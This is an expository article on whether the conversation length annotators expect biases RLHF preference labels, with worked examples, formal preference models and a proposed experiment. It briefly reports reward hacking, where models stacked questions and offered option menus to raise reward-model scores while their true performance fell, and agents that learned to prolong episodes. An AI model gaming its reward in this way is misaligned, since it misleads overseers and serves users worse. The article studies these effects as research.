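# Bias in human preference labels for long multi-turn conversations

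## Preference labels and conversations of many turns

A preference label is a person's recorded judgement that one AI model response is better than another, or a score they give to a single response. Companies that build chatbots collect large numbers of these labels and train their models on them. The people who supply the labels are called annotators, and they may be paid workers or volunteers.

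Annotators often judge responses within a conversation, which may have many turns. A turn is one user message and the model's response to it. An annotator judging the response at turn two may have already read turn nine, or may have read nothing past turn two but expect seven more turns. Either circumstance could change the verdict on the same response, and the label doesn't record the reason for the verdict.

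### How labels train a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then gather preference labels and use them to train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra output layer, which takes in a conversation and a candidate response and gives the response a single numerical score. Finally, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

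The reward model replaces annotators in that last step. Developers use this method because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one.

The link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

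P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37. The model then predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73.

To fit the reward model, developers start from the annotators' recorded choices and adjust the model until those choices become as probable as possible. In practice they minimise the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). In the example that quantity is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so a less probable label changes the scores more. If 73 annotators in 100 prefer A, the difference between the scores settles close to 1.

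Reward models can fit preference labels very well. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested their reward models on comparisons held back from training. For models trained only on helpfulness labels, the predicted probabilities closely matched how often annotators made each choice. This doesn't show that the annotators judged well, because even a perfectly calibrated reward model would reproduce their mistakes at the rates they made them.

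In a conversation, the prompt for each response is everything that came before it. Lambert describes a common practice of unrolling a long conversation into several training examples, one for each turn, with the earlier turns as context. The reward model therefore receives the text up to and including the response. It does not normally receive the number of turns the annotator expected or the later turns the annotator had read. If either affected the label, the reward model can only be fitted as if the effect came from the text.

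RLHF is no longer the only method used at this stage of training. In mathematics and programming, developers can reward answers that pass a program's check, and AI models now supply many of the preference labels that people used to provide. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Four ways to label a conversation

Labelling conditions are everything about a labelling task except the responses, including the instructions, the order, the timing, the pay, and how much of the conversation the screen shows. The task's format causes the largest differences in these conditions, and there are four main formats for labelling conversations.

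**Choosing the next response as the conversation unfolds.** The best-documented historical example is Anthropic's HH-RLHF data (HH stands for "helpful and harmless"), which Bai and colleagues describe in their 2022 paper. They hired workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelance site Upwork. Workers asked the model for help with any text-based task, and the interface showed them two responses. They picked the more helpful and honest one, marked how strongly they preferred it, and continued the conversation from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. In a parallel task, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The first batch held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmfulness.

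The researchers dropped every comparison where the worker had marked the weakest possible preference. They treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight, however strong the preference. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant and did not screen them for agreement with anyone. When they later compared labels on about 320 examples, Anthropic's researchers and the workers agreed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

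Annotators give each of these labels before any later turn exists. Their choice also affects what follows, because the conversation continues only from the chosen response. Nobody finds out how it would have gone after the rejected one. The annotator is also the user, with their own plans for the next few messages. Lambert asks whether the person who writes the prompts should judge the responses, since people may favour a model that agrees with them. He credits the question to the researcher John Schulman. Splitting the roles is awkward because somebody must choose a response before a live conversation can continue.

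**Scoring each turn immediately.** The annotator sees one response, scores it (from 1 to 5, say, or with a thumbs up or down) and moves on to the next turn. This too is an immediate judgement, but the annotator has no other response to compare against. If developers have several scored responses to the same prompt, they can later turn the scores into comparisons by pairing a higher-scored response with a lower-scored one.

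**Scoring earlier turns after the end.** *InterMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents a data set of about 52,600 conversations that mix text and images. Software agents wrote the conversations in advance, and 42% ran to five turns or more. Crowdworkers then rated individual turns on four qualities, including text quality and coherence with the context, before rating the whole conversation on five others. When a conversation is already finished, an annotator can know its length and outcome before scoring the first response. A judgement of an earlier response made after seeing later turns is a retrospective judgement. An interface that reveals a finished conversation one turn at a time would still produce immediate judgements.

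**Comparing whole conversations.** In the human evaluation for *EthicMind* (2026), a system for emotionally and ethically sensitive dialogue, annotators read two complete conversations from different systems, in random order and without the systems' names. They chose the conversation they preferred overall or marked a tie. Several annotators, paid about $12 an hour, judged each pair, and the majority decided the result. These labels were used to evaluate systems, but a developer could also train on labels of this kind. Each label would then cover every response in a conversation, and the developer would have to decide how much credit each response deserves. That decision depends on what a preference over a whole sequence means.

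Chen and colleagues found some evidence that whole-conversation and turn-level preference labels are not interchangeable. They trained models to predict each kind of label from the other, and found it consistently easier to predict turn-level preferences from whole-conversation ones than the reverse. They explain this by suggesting that overall preferences are steadier, while judgements of single turns are short-term and depend more on context, but they did not test this explanation separately. If this explanation is right, labelling conditions are more likely to affect turn-level labels.

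### Three things called length

"Length" can mean the number of words in a response, the number of turns a conversation actually has (its realised length), or the number of turns an annotator expects it to have (its expected length).

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) describes the well-known preference for wordier responses as a tendency of reward models to mistake verbosity for quality. This preference concerns only the number of words in a response, so it is not evidence about the effect of the number of turns, real or expected.

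A conversation's realised length can easily differ from the length an annotator expects. Suppose two annotators read the same three turns of a conversation that breaks off there, but one has instructions that mention up to four turns and the other has instructions that mention up to twenty. The annotator who expects twenty turns might welcome a response that opens with a clarifying question, since there is plenty of time to use the answer, while the one who expects four might find the same question a waste of a turn. This is a guess about how people would behave, but it illustrates how expected length could affect preference labels even when realised length is the same.

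Workers can also form expectations without any instruction. A worker who had finished dozens of the HH-RLHF conversations would probably expect about four choices in the next one. Pay may also matter, because a worker paid a fixed fee per task has more reason to end the conversation sooner than one paid by the hour. Bai and colleagues note that they could easily pay by the hour on Upwork.

An annotator who judges a turn immediately can only estimate how long the conversation will be. One who judges after the end may know the actual length, so any influence of expected length would have to come from impressions formed while reading. An annotator who reaches turn five and then goes back to score turn two is between these cases, having seen some of what followed but still guessing about the rest.

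### Bias, random error and disagreement

Calling a label biased requires some idea of the right label. The target judgement is what the label is meant to record, for example "which response is more helpful and honest, given the conversation so far". Bias is a systematic departure from the target judgement in a particular direction.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, assumes that a model's outputs have a true quality that is knowable in principle, even if no annotator can see it at the time. It therefore counts limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error. This assumption suits computer code that either runs or fails better than it suits advice to a grieving person. For such advice, it may be safer to define the target of the labels as the judgement an annotator would give under stated conditions.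 In long conversations, the choice of target determines whether a later turn that reveals the user's real problem counts as useful information or a distraction.

Random errors, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button, don't systematically favour either response. Suppose that 55 annotators in 100 would prefer response A to response B if they all gave the target judgement. If one label in ten then flips at random, the count for A falls to 54 on average, and the reward model will still score A higher. Now suppose instead that a labelling condition leads ten of the hundred to switch from A to B and none from B to A. The count for A falls to 45, and the reward model learns to score B higher. Collecting more labels under the same condition would only make this wrong ranking more likely.

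Two annotators can give opposite labels and both be reporting their own views correctly. Such disagreement can be very large. For *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark of how models clarify what users want, annotators judged whether 421 user messages sounded natural. The share an individual annotator called natural ranged from 11.9% to 100%. Agreement beyond chance was 0.057, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. That figure is probably low partly because the ratings were lopsided, with majorities calling 82.1% of the messages natural. Most of the disagreements were also between neighbouring grades. Still, some annotators plainly had a much stricter idea of "natural" than others, though the ratings don't show which of them, if any, were biased.

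The 63% agreement between researchers and workers in the HH-RLHF data is ambiguous in the same way. It could result from careless workers, from the two groups wanting different things from an assistant, or from a labelling condition that affected only the workers. High agreement is just as ambiguous. If every annotator sees the same misleading instruction, they may agree with each other more, and a majority vote will not remove the error.

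*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument formally for annotators in distress. Using the Bradley-Terry model, it argues that a systematic effect on their labels can reach the trained model even when RLHF averages over many labels. It also examines effects that are correlated across annotators who work under shared conditions. Its numbers are illustrative and have not yet been checked empirically, so the paper shows how bias could reach the model but not how large it would be. An effect of expected length could reach the model in the same way, since annotators on one project usually have the same instructions.

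### Why the question arises now

Psychologists have studied the quirks of human judgement for decades, but the people who train AI models have mostly accepted preference labels without question, and some in the field have begun to criticise this. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, published by the AI Security Institute in 2026, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to overseeing finished systems, yet their cognitive and social properties remain "strikingly under-examined". They name five bottlenecks in human supervision, the first of which is "biased and context-sensitive judgement". Another, limited counterfactual reasoning, clearly matters for long conversations, because an annotator may have to imagine a conversation that never took place in order to judge an early response fairly.

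In their workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues make the stronger claim that context effects and anchoring (the pull of an initial number on later estimates) contaminate the feedback that trains production systems. They concede that research on these effects has rarely been applied to open-ended language. The contamination is therefore a reasonable inference, but the proposal does not measure it.

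Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) are more cautious. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they list biases from the psychological literature that "could influence" the people who rate AI responses. Primacy and recency effects lead people to give extra weight to whatever came first or last. Egocentric bias leads them to treat their own views as the norm, self-enhancement bias to think too well of themselves, and acquiescence bias to agree readily. The list also includes risk-aversion and myopia, or too much attention to the near term. Recency and myopia seem the most likely to matter over many turns, because both concern how people weigh things that happen at different times. But the studies behind the list come from general research on judgement, and Shah and colleagues present these biases only as possible influences.

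The September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook still lists as open questions how the context of the work shapes annotators' preferences and whether repetitive labelling changes them. Outsiders can check little because, according to Lambert, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind it. The published literature seems to lack even the simplest direct test of whether expected conversation length affects labels. That test would show two groups of annotators the same opening turns, lead one group to expect a short conversation and the other a long one, and compare their labels for the same early response.

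## What a judgement of an earlier response should depend on

If that test found that annotators who expected a long conversation labelled the same early response differently from those who didn't, it wouldn't show that either group was biased. People with plenty of time left reasonably make different choices from people with almost none, and anyone judging those choices may reasonably take the remaining time into account. Whether they should do so depends on the target judgement, and an instruction such as "pick the better response" leaves open at least three possibilities for what that judgement is.

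An annotator might judge an earlier response only by what it gives the user at that turn. Another might judge whether it was the best choice given what the model could know at the time, including how long the conversation was likely to last. A third might judge its realised benefit, meaning how much it helped in the conversation that followed. A response can be a good choice with no realised benefit, as when a model asks a sensible question just before the user leaves. A lucky guess about what an ambiguous request means may have been a poor choice even though it turned out well.

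### When a clarifying question pays off

Take a user who sends an ambiguous request. Response A answers at once, guessing at the meaning. It is worth 5 units of benefit to the user, and each later turn is worth 1. Response B asks a clarifying question, which is worth 0 at that turn, but the user's reply makes each later turn worth 2. Over a conversation of T turns the totals are

A: 5 + (T − 1)

B: 2(T − 1)

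B is ahead when T − 1 is greater than 5, so only when T exceeds 6. At exactly six turns both total 10.

Now suppose the conversation in fact ends after four turns, whichever response the user gets. One annotator had expected four turns and another had expected twelve. If both reason correctly, they should give these verdicts:

| Target judgement | Expected 4 turns | Expected 12 turns |
|---|---|---|
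| In itself | A, 5 to 0 | A, 5 to 0 |
| As a choice | A, 8 to 6 | B, 22 to 16 |
| Realised benefit | A, 8 to 6 | A, 8 to 6 |

Expected length rightly reverses the judgement of the choice, but it should not affect the other two judgements. So if these annotators disagreed about realised benefit after reading the complete transcript, at least one of them would be wrong.

Annotators rarely expect an exact number of turns. Because both totals increase linearly with T, only the average length they expect matters, and A's expected lead is 6 minus that average. Suppose four in five conversations end after three turns and the fifth runs to 23. The average is seven, so B is better by one unit on average, even though A is better in 80% of conversations. An annotator who pictures a typical conversation will therefore choose the wrong response.

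An annotator who ignores the rare long conversation has the right information but misuses it. Another might reason correctly from a false belief, for example because the instructions mention twenty turns when real users leave after four. Telling annotators how long conversations usually last would correct that false belief, but it wouldn't correct the first annotator's mistake.

Realised benefit is also hard to judge because an annotator who reads a finished conversation that began with B still has to imagine the one that A would have started, and an earlier expectation of twelve turns could easily influence what they imagine. If the transcript breaks off but the user continues elsewhere, the total length is still unknown, so it is again reasonable to use an expected length.

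Realised benefit can also be hard to trace to a single response. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, trained a model to predict how users of a mental-health chatbot would behave after each response, including what they would write next and whether they would return days later. Predicted return differed little between candidate responses. The selected response had a median advantage of 0.010, compared with 0.140 for a weighted mix of many behavioural signals. The results also depended on how benefit was defined. In simulated conversations, selecting responses that drew agreement and appreciation raised predicted return, but users wrote shorter messages and mentioned less distress, apparently because they were disclosing less.

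### Do labels undervalue questions?

In the example, anyone who judges each response on its own will always choose A. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that something like this happens in practice. Annotators who judge before the next turn may favour a complete but presumptuous answer over a clarifying question whose value they can't yet see. The paper proposes "double-turn" labels, where the annotator answers the clarifying question and reads the model's next response before saying which opening response was better.

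They tested this with simulated annotators, built from search queries to which different people had given different correct answers. For each query, the preferred opening was the one that led the most simulated users to the answer they wanted, with ties going to the direct answer. The main comparison used models that always asked a question, so it tested which question to ask, not whether to ask one. They trained some of these models on double-turn labels and others on the scores of an existing reward model, fitted to more than 3.8 million single-turn preferences. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of expected answers a system finds with the share of its answers that are right. Across three base models, double-turn labels raised F1 from 28.3 to 32.8, from 30.9 to 36.5 and from 29.5 to 33.9.

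These gains support looking a turn ahead, but the double-turn labels also used the known correct answers, which the reward model did not have, and this may explain some of the improvement. The experiment also can't show that human annotators undervalue questions, because no people supplied labels.

*Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues more broadly that labels collected within a single session favour smooth, agreeable responses over ones that help later. The paper does not measure this effect, and there is at least one counterexample, in which a reward model evidently overvalued questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that models raised their reward scores by stacking up questions and offering users menus of options, while their results on a separate evaluation eventually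 got worse.

### Partial return and regret

Researchers in reinforcement learning have two formal models of what people compare when they state a preference, and both divide behaviour into segments. In a conversation, the state s is everything said up to the latest user message, the action a is the model's response, and a segment σ is one or more responses in a row. Each response has a reward r, which the annotator perceives but never writes down.

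In the partial-return model, people add up the rewards inside each segment and tend to prefer the larger sum:

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(Σr over σ₁ − Σr over σ₂)

Here logistic is the Bradley-Terry curve, which turns a difference between scores into a probability. Nothing that happens after the segment counts.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed regret as an alternative. Let V*(s) be the total reward to expect from state s onwards if every choice from there is the best available, and let Q*(s, a) be the total to expect after taking action a first and choosing perfectly afterwards. The regret of a segment is the amount its choices throw away:

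regret(σ) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = logistic(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

The best possible response has zero regret and any other has positive regret.

If we treat each response in the clarifying-question example as a segment of length one, the partial return model compares 5 with 0 and predicts that an annotator will choose A with probability 0.993, however long the annotator expects the conversation to be. Under the regret model, the probability depends on that expected length. If the annotator expects four turns, A has no regret and B has a regret of 2, so the probability of choosing A is 0.88. If the annotator expects twelve turns, A has a regret of 6 and the probability falls to about 0.002. Partial return over a single response therefore corresponds to judging the response in itself, while regret corresponds to judging it as a choice.

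Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and in the other, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip, because the only penalty on screen is for the scrape. Most people would surely prefer the second. Partial return can also reward luck, since it counts a winning lottery ticket as a good purchase. The two models agree if both segments start from the same state, run to the end and involve no chance, so the distinction would matter less when an annotator compares two complete conversations that open with the same message.

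To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught Mechanical Turk workers a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. The van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, with small penalties along the way. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives. Removing workers who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss, which is roughly equivalent to giving the choices people made probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the drive that had improved the van's position more.

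The advantage is real but modest, and these workers had learned the rules and could see the whole map, whereas an annotator in the middle of a conversation can't see everywhere it could lead. The regret model depends on people being able to recognise good decisions, which is less plausible the less they know about the task. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface, and later experiments investigated this possibility.

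### One turn at a time

A developer with labels for single responses has to decide how much later turns should count in training. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets this by shrinking later rewards, so that a conversation is worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Every turn counts equally if γ = 1, and only the current response counts if γ = 0. Researchers call the second case a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where one pull of the lever does not affect the next.

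In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual training method treats conversations in this way, even though what a chatbot says clearly affects what the user says next. Their examples include ChatGPT, Llama 2 and the models of Bai and colleagues, and they call setting γ to zero "an unexplained decision". If annotators follow partial return, preference labels can't show what γ should be, because the sum over a single response is just r₀ and the labels are the same whatever γ the annotator has in mind. Two years later, Zhu and colleagues still say the dominant form of RLHF works turn by turn.

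Read literally, this method should produce models that always choose response A, but Knox and colleagues interpret it differently. If annotators judge by regret, training recovers the optimal advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is regret with the sign reversed, rather than a reward. The annotator has already considered later turns, so a model that picks the highest-scoring response at each turn makes the best long-run choice. The discount factor drops out, and the same method has a sensible justification. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) likewise notes that the usual method follows from either model of preference. But in slides on their paper, Knox, Stone and colleagues call it a hypothesis that annotators' preferences are based on regret, and the grid-world workers' preferences are weak evidence about how people rate chatbots.

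If the hypothesis is true, the labels legitimately depend on how long annotators expect the conversation to last, and the trained model inherits that expectation. If annotators expect twelve turns, the advantage is −6 for A and 0 for B, so the model learns to ask the question. If real users leave after four turns, asking it leaves each of them two units worse off, even though no annotator reasoned badly.

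Less obviously, labels can favour the worse response when annotators differ in how many turns they expect. Suppose 60% of annotators expect four turns and 40% expect fourteen, and real conversations divide the same way. The average is eight turns, so B is better by two units. But under the regret model, the first group chooses A with probability 0.88 and the second almost never does, which gives A about 53% of the labels. A reward model trained without information about each annotator's expectations will rank A higher, because it learns how many annotators favoured each response, while the correct ranking also depends on how much the responses differ in value in long conversations.

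Developers can also cause problems by adding up scores learned this way over many turns. The sum is safe if the scores exactly match the true advantages, because the best response in any state has an advantage of zero, so the highest possible total is zero and only the best choices reach it. But preference labels determine only the differences between scores, so adding 1 to every score would fit the labels equally well. Ten turns of best responses would then total 10 and three turns would total 3, which would reward the model for prolonging the conversation. Subtracting 1 from every score instead would reward it for ending early.

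Knox and colleagues found such effects in small simulated grid worlds in their 2023 preprint, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. They could predict whether an agent would seek or avoid the end of an episode from whether the highest total reward available from going round a loop was positive or negative. This rule correctly predicted which of two methods would do better in 73 of the 75 runs where they differed. Nobody had told these agents that long or short episodes were good, so a chatbot's tendency to prolong conversations is not by itself evidence that its annotators liked long ones.

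Some developers take the job of looking ahead away from annotators. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a response by the expected value of the whole conversation it leads to:

score(response) = E[R*(conversation so far + response + future turns)]

R* adds a rating of how engaging the exchange was to a measure of success at the user's task, then subtracts a penalty for the amount of text. A second language model plays the user and simulates the next one, two or three turns, depending on the window chosen. In a document-writing task, these scores trained better models than rewards for the immediate response did, and longer windows generally helped. The window writes an expected length into the program, where anyone can inspect it. Wu and colleagues also give a reason for care with the arithmetic of response A and response B. A good introduction and a good conclusion, drafted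 separately, may not make a coherent article, so the value of a conversation need not be the sum of the values of its turns.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, deliberately leave foresight to the overseer. Their method trains an AI system on one step at a time, rewarding it for the immediate result plus the overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The aim is to stop the system from learning long strategies that earn high reward in ways people can't follow. They therefore argue that approval should reflect whether a plan looks good beforehand, not how it turns out. In one of their grid worlds, the method still worked when the overseer's foresight had random errors, if the agent was allowed to plan somewhat further ahead itself. That experiment doesn't cover systematic errors, such as a mistaken expectation that every annotator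 shares. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, but it shows that a developer can want labels that depend on expected length.

### Whose judgement is the label meant to record?

A developer who has decided whether to judge the response in itself, the choice or the realised benefit must still decide whose view counts. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three accounts of what annotators are for. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to review, supply evidence about something, or exercise authority over how the system should behave. Coyne does not discuss expected length, but each account has fairly clear implications for it.

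If annotators extend the designers' judgement, bias is any systematic departure from what the designers would have said. Designers who want each response judged as part of a four-turn conversation can overrule an annotator who had twelve turns in mind, however long real conversations are. Coyne's example is InstructGPT. Its developers at OpenAI wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by agreement with their own labels. Such screening can't detect an expectation that annotators and designers share. Strictly, a shared expectation wouldn't be bias, since the designers' judgement is the standard, but designers who later saw how long real conversations last might well want to change that standard.

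When annotators supply evidence about a fact, such as which response leaves users better off, the designers can be wrong about that fact too. In this case real conversation lengths matter, and an annotator who knows them gives better evidence than one who doesn't. Coyne puts Bai and colleagues' work in this category because they left so much to their workers' own judgement.

Evidence can also be about what a community thinks. If most people find clarifying questions irritating, a label that records their irritation is accurate even if the questions would have saved them time. Bias then means a mismatch between the annotators and the community. Workers who label short conversations all day might have much less or much more patience with questions than ordinary users. Here Coyne would keep the percentage on each side instead of a majority verdict, because the spread of opinion is what is being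 studied.

Authority is the hardest case. On this account, a representative group of annotators decides the matter as a small legislature might, and its verdict counts because of who gave it. The group has no independent right answer to miss, although Coyne says that its discretion has limits and that a ruling on harm must at least express a reasonable view of harm. So a group that knows how long conversations last and prefers quick answers is not biased. But if a quirk of the interface had convinced its members that every conversation would end after four turns, they would have ruled on a different question from the one the developer thought it had asked.

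Developers can't freely combine these accounts. Removing annotators who disagree with the designers makes sense if the annotators are there to extend the designers' judgement, but it destroys the independence that authority requires. Coyne finds that many instructions don't specify which role annotators have, and suggests that this partly explains why annotators so often disagree. The instructions could also leave them unsure how far ahead to look, which would add to the disagreement. Neither kind of disagreement would be due to carelessness.

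Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate questions and handling each appropriately. In a long conversation, whether an answer was correct is a factual question. Whether a clarifying question was likely to help is also largely factual, given records of how conversations go. How much patience a chatbot should require of its users is not a factual question, so either the designers or a representative group would have to decide it. Someone must still decide how much the answer to each annotation question counts toward the final score, a problem Coyne acknowledges but does not solve.

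## How to measure an effect of expected length

Researchers need to know whether expected length has an effect before they can argue about whether that effect is a bias. The easiest test uses existing labels, but its result would be almost impossible to interpret. It would compare the scores of turn-2 responses from conversations that ended after about five turns with the scores of turn-2 responses from conversations that ran to twenty.

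### Why short and long conversations aren't comparable

People leave conversations that go badly. If a poor response at turn 2 drives users away, short conversations will contain more poor turn-2 responses than long ones, and the scores will differ even if annotators ignore length. Similarly, in *Dropouts on the Web*, respondents who quit a web survey often reported less interest and a heavier burden than those who stayed, and the quality of their answers had fallen before they quit.

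Hard tasks have the opposite effect. A user debugging a large program may need twenty turns, and the early responses will probably be worse than the answer to an easy question. Since the two effects can cancel out, we would learn as little from finding no difference between short and long conversations as from finding a big one.

A further problem is that realised length could change labels through forgetting or fatigue, whatever length the annotator expected. Someone who goes back to turn two from turn twenty has read eighteen turns since, compared with three in a five-turn conversation, and may also be tired. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, shuffled blocks of survey questions and found that people answered questions faster, more briefly and more uniformly when they came later in the survey.

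Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, such as the type of task, but not for those they haven't. It is better to keep the actual length fixed and vary only the length people expect. Exercise scientists tried this in *Effect of expected exercise duration on physiological and psychological variables*. Twenty cyclists rode two 20-minute bouts at the same power, but were told to expect 20 minutes in the first and 40 in the second. The longer announcement always came second, so any effect of expectation can't be separated from the effect of having ridden before. An annotation experiment can avoid this by assigning announcements at random.

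### A random announcement

The researchers need five-turn conversation openings with two candidate responses at turn two. As before, response A must always answer directly and response B must always ask a clarifying question. If the researchers assigned the letters arbitrarily, a shift towards questions would favour A in some conversations and B in others, and would cancel out in the average. Turns three to five can follow from only one of the two responses, so the researchers need two versions of each opening, one continuing from each response, and should show both versions equally often to each group.

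The experiment then has five steps:

1. Recruit annotators for a fixed amount of work at a fixed rate of pay, and screen out inattentive ones before the groups differ in any way.
2. Randomly assign each annotator to one of two groups. Tell one group that every conversation has 5 turns and the other that every conversation has 20.
3. Explain that annotators will read only the first five turns, and show both groups the same ones.
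4. Ask which turn-2 response was better, in words that make the target judgement clear.
5. After the last conversation, ask how many turns the annotator thought the conversations had.

The tasks, users, responses and amount of reading are the same in both groups, so any difference in labels beyond chance comes from the announcement.

An annotator who is told that a conversation ended after five turns may infer that the user was satisfied or gave up, and judge turn two accordingly. Researchers can prevent this by having software set each length in advance and telling the annotators that it did. They can also make both announced lengths true by ending one copy of each conversation at turn five and continuing another to turn twenty.

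Step 3 deals with workload. Annotators who expect to read twenty turns may hurry through the first five because of the amount of work they expect, rather than the expected length of the conversation itself. The groups still differ in that the 5-turn group has reached the end of the conversation when it judges and the 20-turn group hasn't. A third group that expects 10 turns would help, since its conversations would also be unfinished.

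The researchers should announce the conversation's length only after annotators have enrolled. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Galesic and Bosnjak's experiment, 75% of people started a questionnaire announced as 10 minutes long, against 65% for 20 minutes and 62% for 30. If annotators could turn the job down on hearing "20 turns", those who remained might be unusually patient, and patient people may like clarifying questions more. Some annotators will still quit partway, so the researchers should report how many left each group.

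The closest existing design is probably the one in *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), which randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of a task. Each annotator marked hate speech and offensive language in up to 50 tweets. All five versions covered the same 3,000 tweets and differed only in how they arranged the questions on screen, yet the share of labels that marked hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%. The study used tweets rather than conversations, but it shows that randomly assigning annotators to labelling conditions can detect differences of a few percentage points.

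A separate set of annotators should judge each pair immediately after turn two, again told at random to expect 5 or 20 turns. If the same people judged at both points, someone who chose A at turn two might stick with it at turn five. Annotators also shouldn't be able to revise their choices. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) describes a task with this restriction, where workers rated the emotion in one utterance at a time and could not go back.

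These immediate judgements show whether the announcement affects labels as soon as annotators read the two responses. If it shifts immediate labels by five points but doesn't shift retrospective labels, reading three more turns has probably cancelled its effect. Comparing the two groups' raw labels would be less useful, because the retrospective group has also learned something about the user from turns three to five.

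### Belief and surprise

Some annotators will miss or disbelieve the announcement. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, show that dropping those who give the wrong length in step 5 can bias the result, even if equal shares fail in each group. Suppose one annotator in ten fails in each group. If those who fail in the 5-turn group mostly like quick answers and those who fail in the 20-turn group mostly like questions, dropping them leaves two groups whose preferences would differ even without the announcement.

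Aronow and colleagues showed the problem by repeating a survey experiment about nuclear weapons with 2,733 people. The original researchers had dropped everyone who failed the check and found a clear difference between two of the treatments. When Aronow and colleagues kept people who failed, the two treatments gave practically indistinguishable results.

Comparing all participants by the group they were assigned to is therefore safer, because it estimates the effect of the announcement whether or not people believed it. The belief check still helps interpret the result. For example, if both groups thought the conversations had about ten turns, similar labels would give little evidence about the effect of expected length.

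In a further condition, the announced length is wrong. *Effect of anticipation during unknown or unexpected exercise duration* describes a treadmill study that can serve as a model. In one trial, the researchers told sixteen runners to run for 10 minutes, then at 10 minutes told them to run for another 10. Ratings of exertion rose between minutes 10 and 11, compared with the other trials, although the treadmill's speed stayed the same. Eston, Stansfield and colleagues (2012) used the same design for running and cycling in *Effect of deception and expected exercise duration on psychological and physiological variables*.

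After turn five, just before the judgement, half of the annotators in each group would be told that the conversation had the other length, and the rest would see a message confirming the length they had already been told. Annotators switched from 5 turns to 20 would judge with the same expectation as those who expected 20 throughout, but would have read the transcript with a different one. If these two groups give different labels, their expectations may have affected what they noticed or remembered. If they give the same labels, and both differ from annotators who expected 5 turns throughout, expectation probably affects labels at the moment of choice. Surprise itself could also change labels. Annotators switched from 20 turns to 5 are a useful comparison because they are surprised in the opposite direction.

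Announcing a false conversation length works only once per person, because annotators have little reason to trust a second announcement after the first proves false. It is best done in the last conversation of a session and explained afterwards.

### What the model estimates

The quantity that an experiment sets out to estimate is its estimand. Here it is

effect = P(A preferred, told 20 turns) − P(A preferred, told 5 turns)

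averaged over annotators and conversations. It is negative if expecting a long conversation makes people more willing to choose the clarifying question.

This average doesn't show which pairs changed. A mixed-effects logistic model gives more detail:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + βD + γL + δ(D × L) + annotator effect + conversation effect

P is the probability that a particular annotator prefers A in a particular conversation. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley-Terry model measures differences in reward. D is how much better A is than B, as rated by separate annotators who were not told how long the conversation would be. L is 0 for annotators told to expect 5 turns and 1 for those told to expect 20. The annotator effect accounts for people who generally like direct answers, and the conversation effect accounts for pairs where annotators favour A for reasons D doesn't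 capture.

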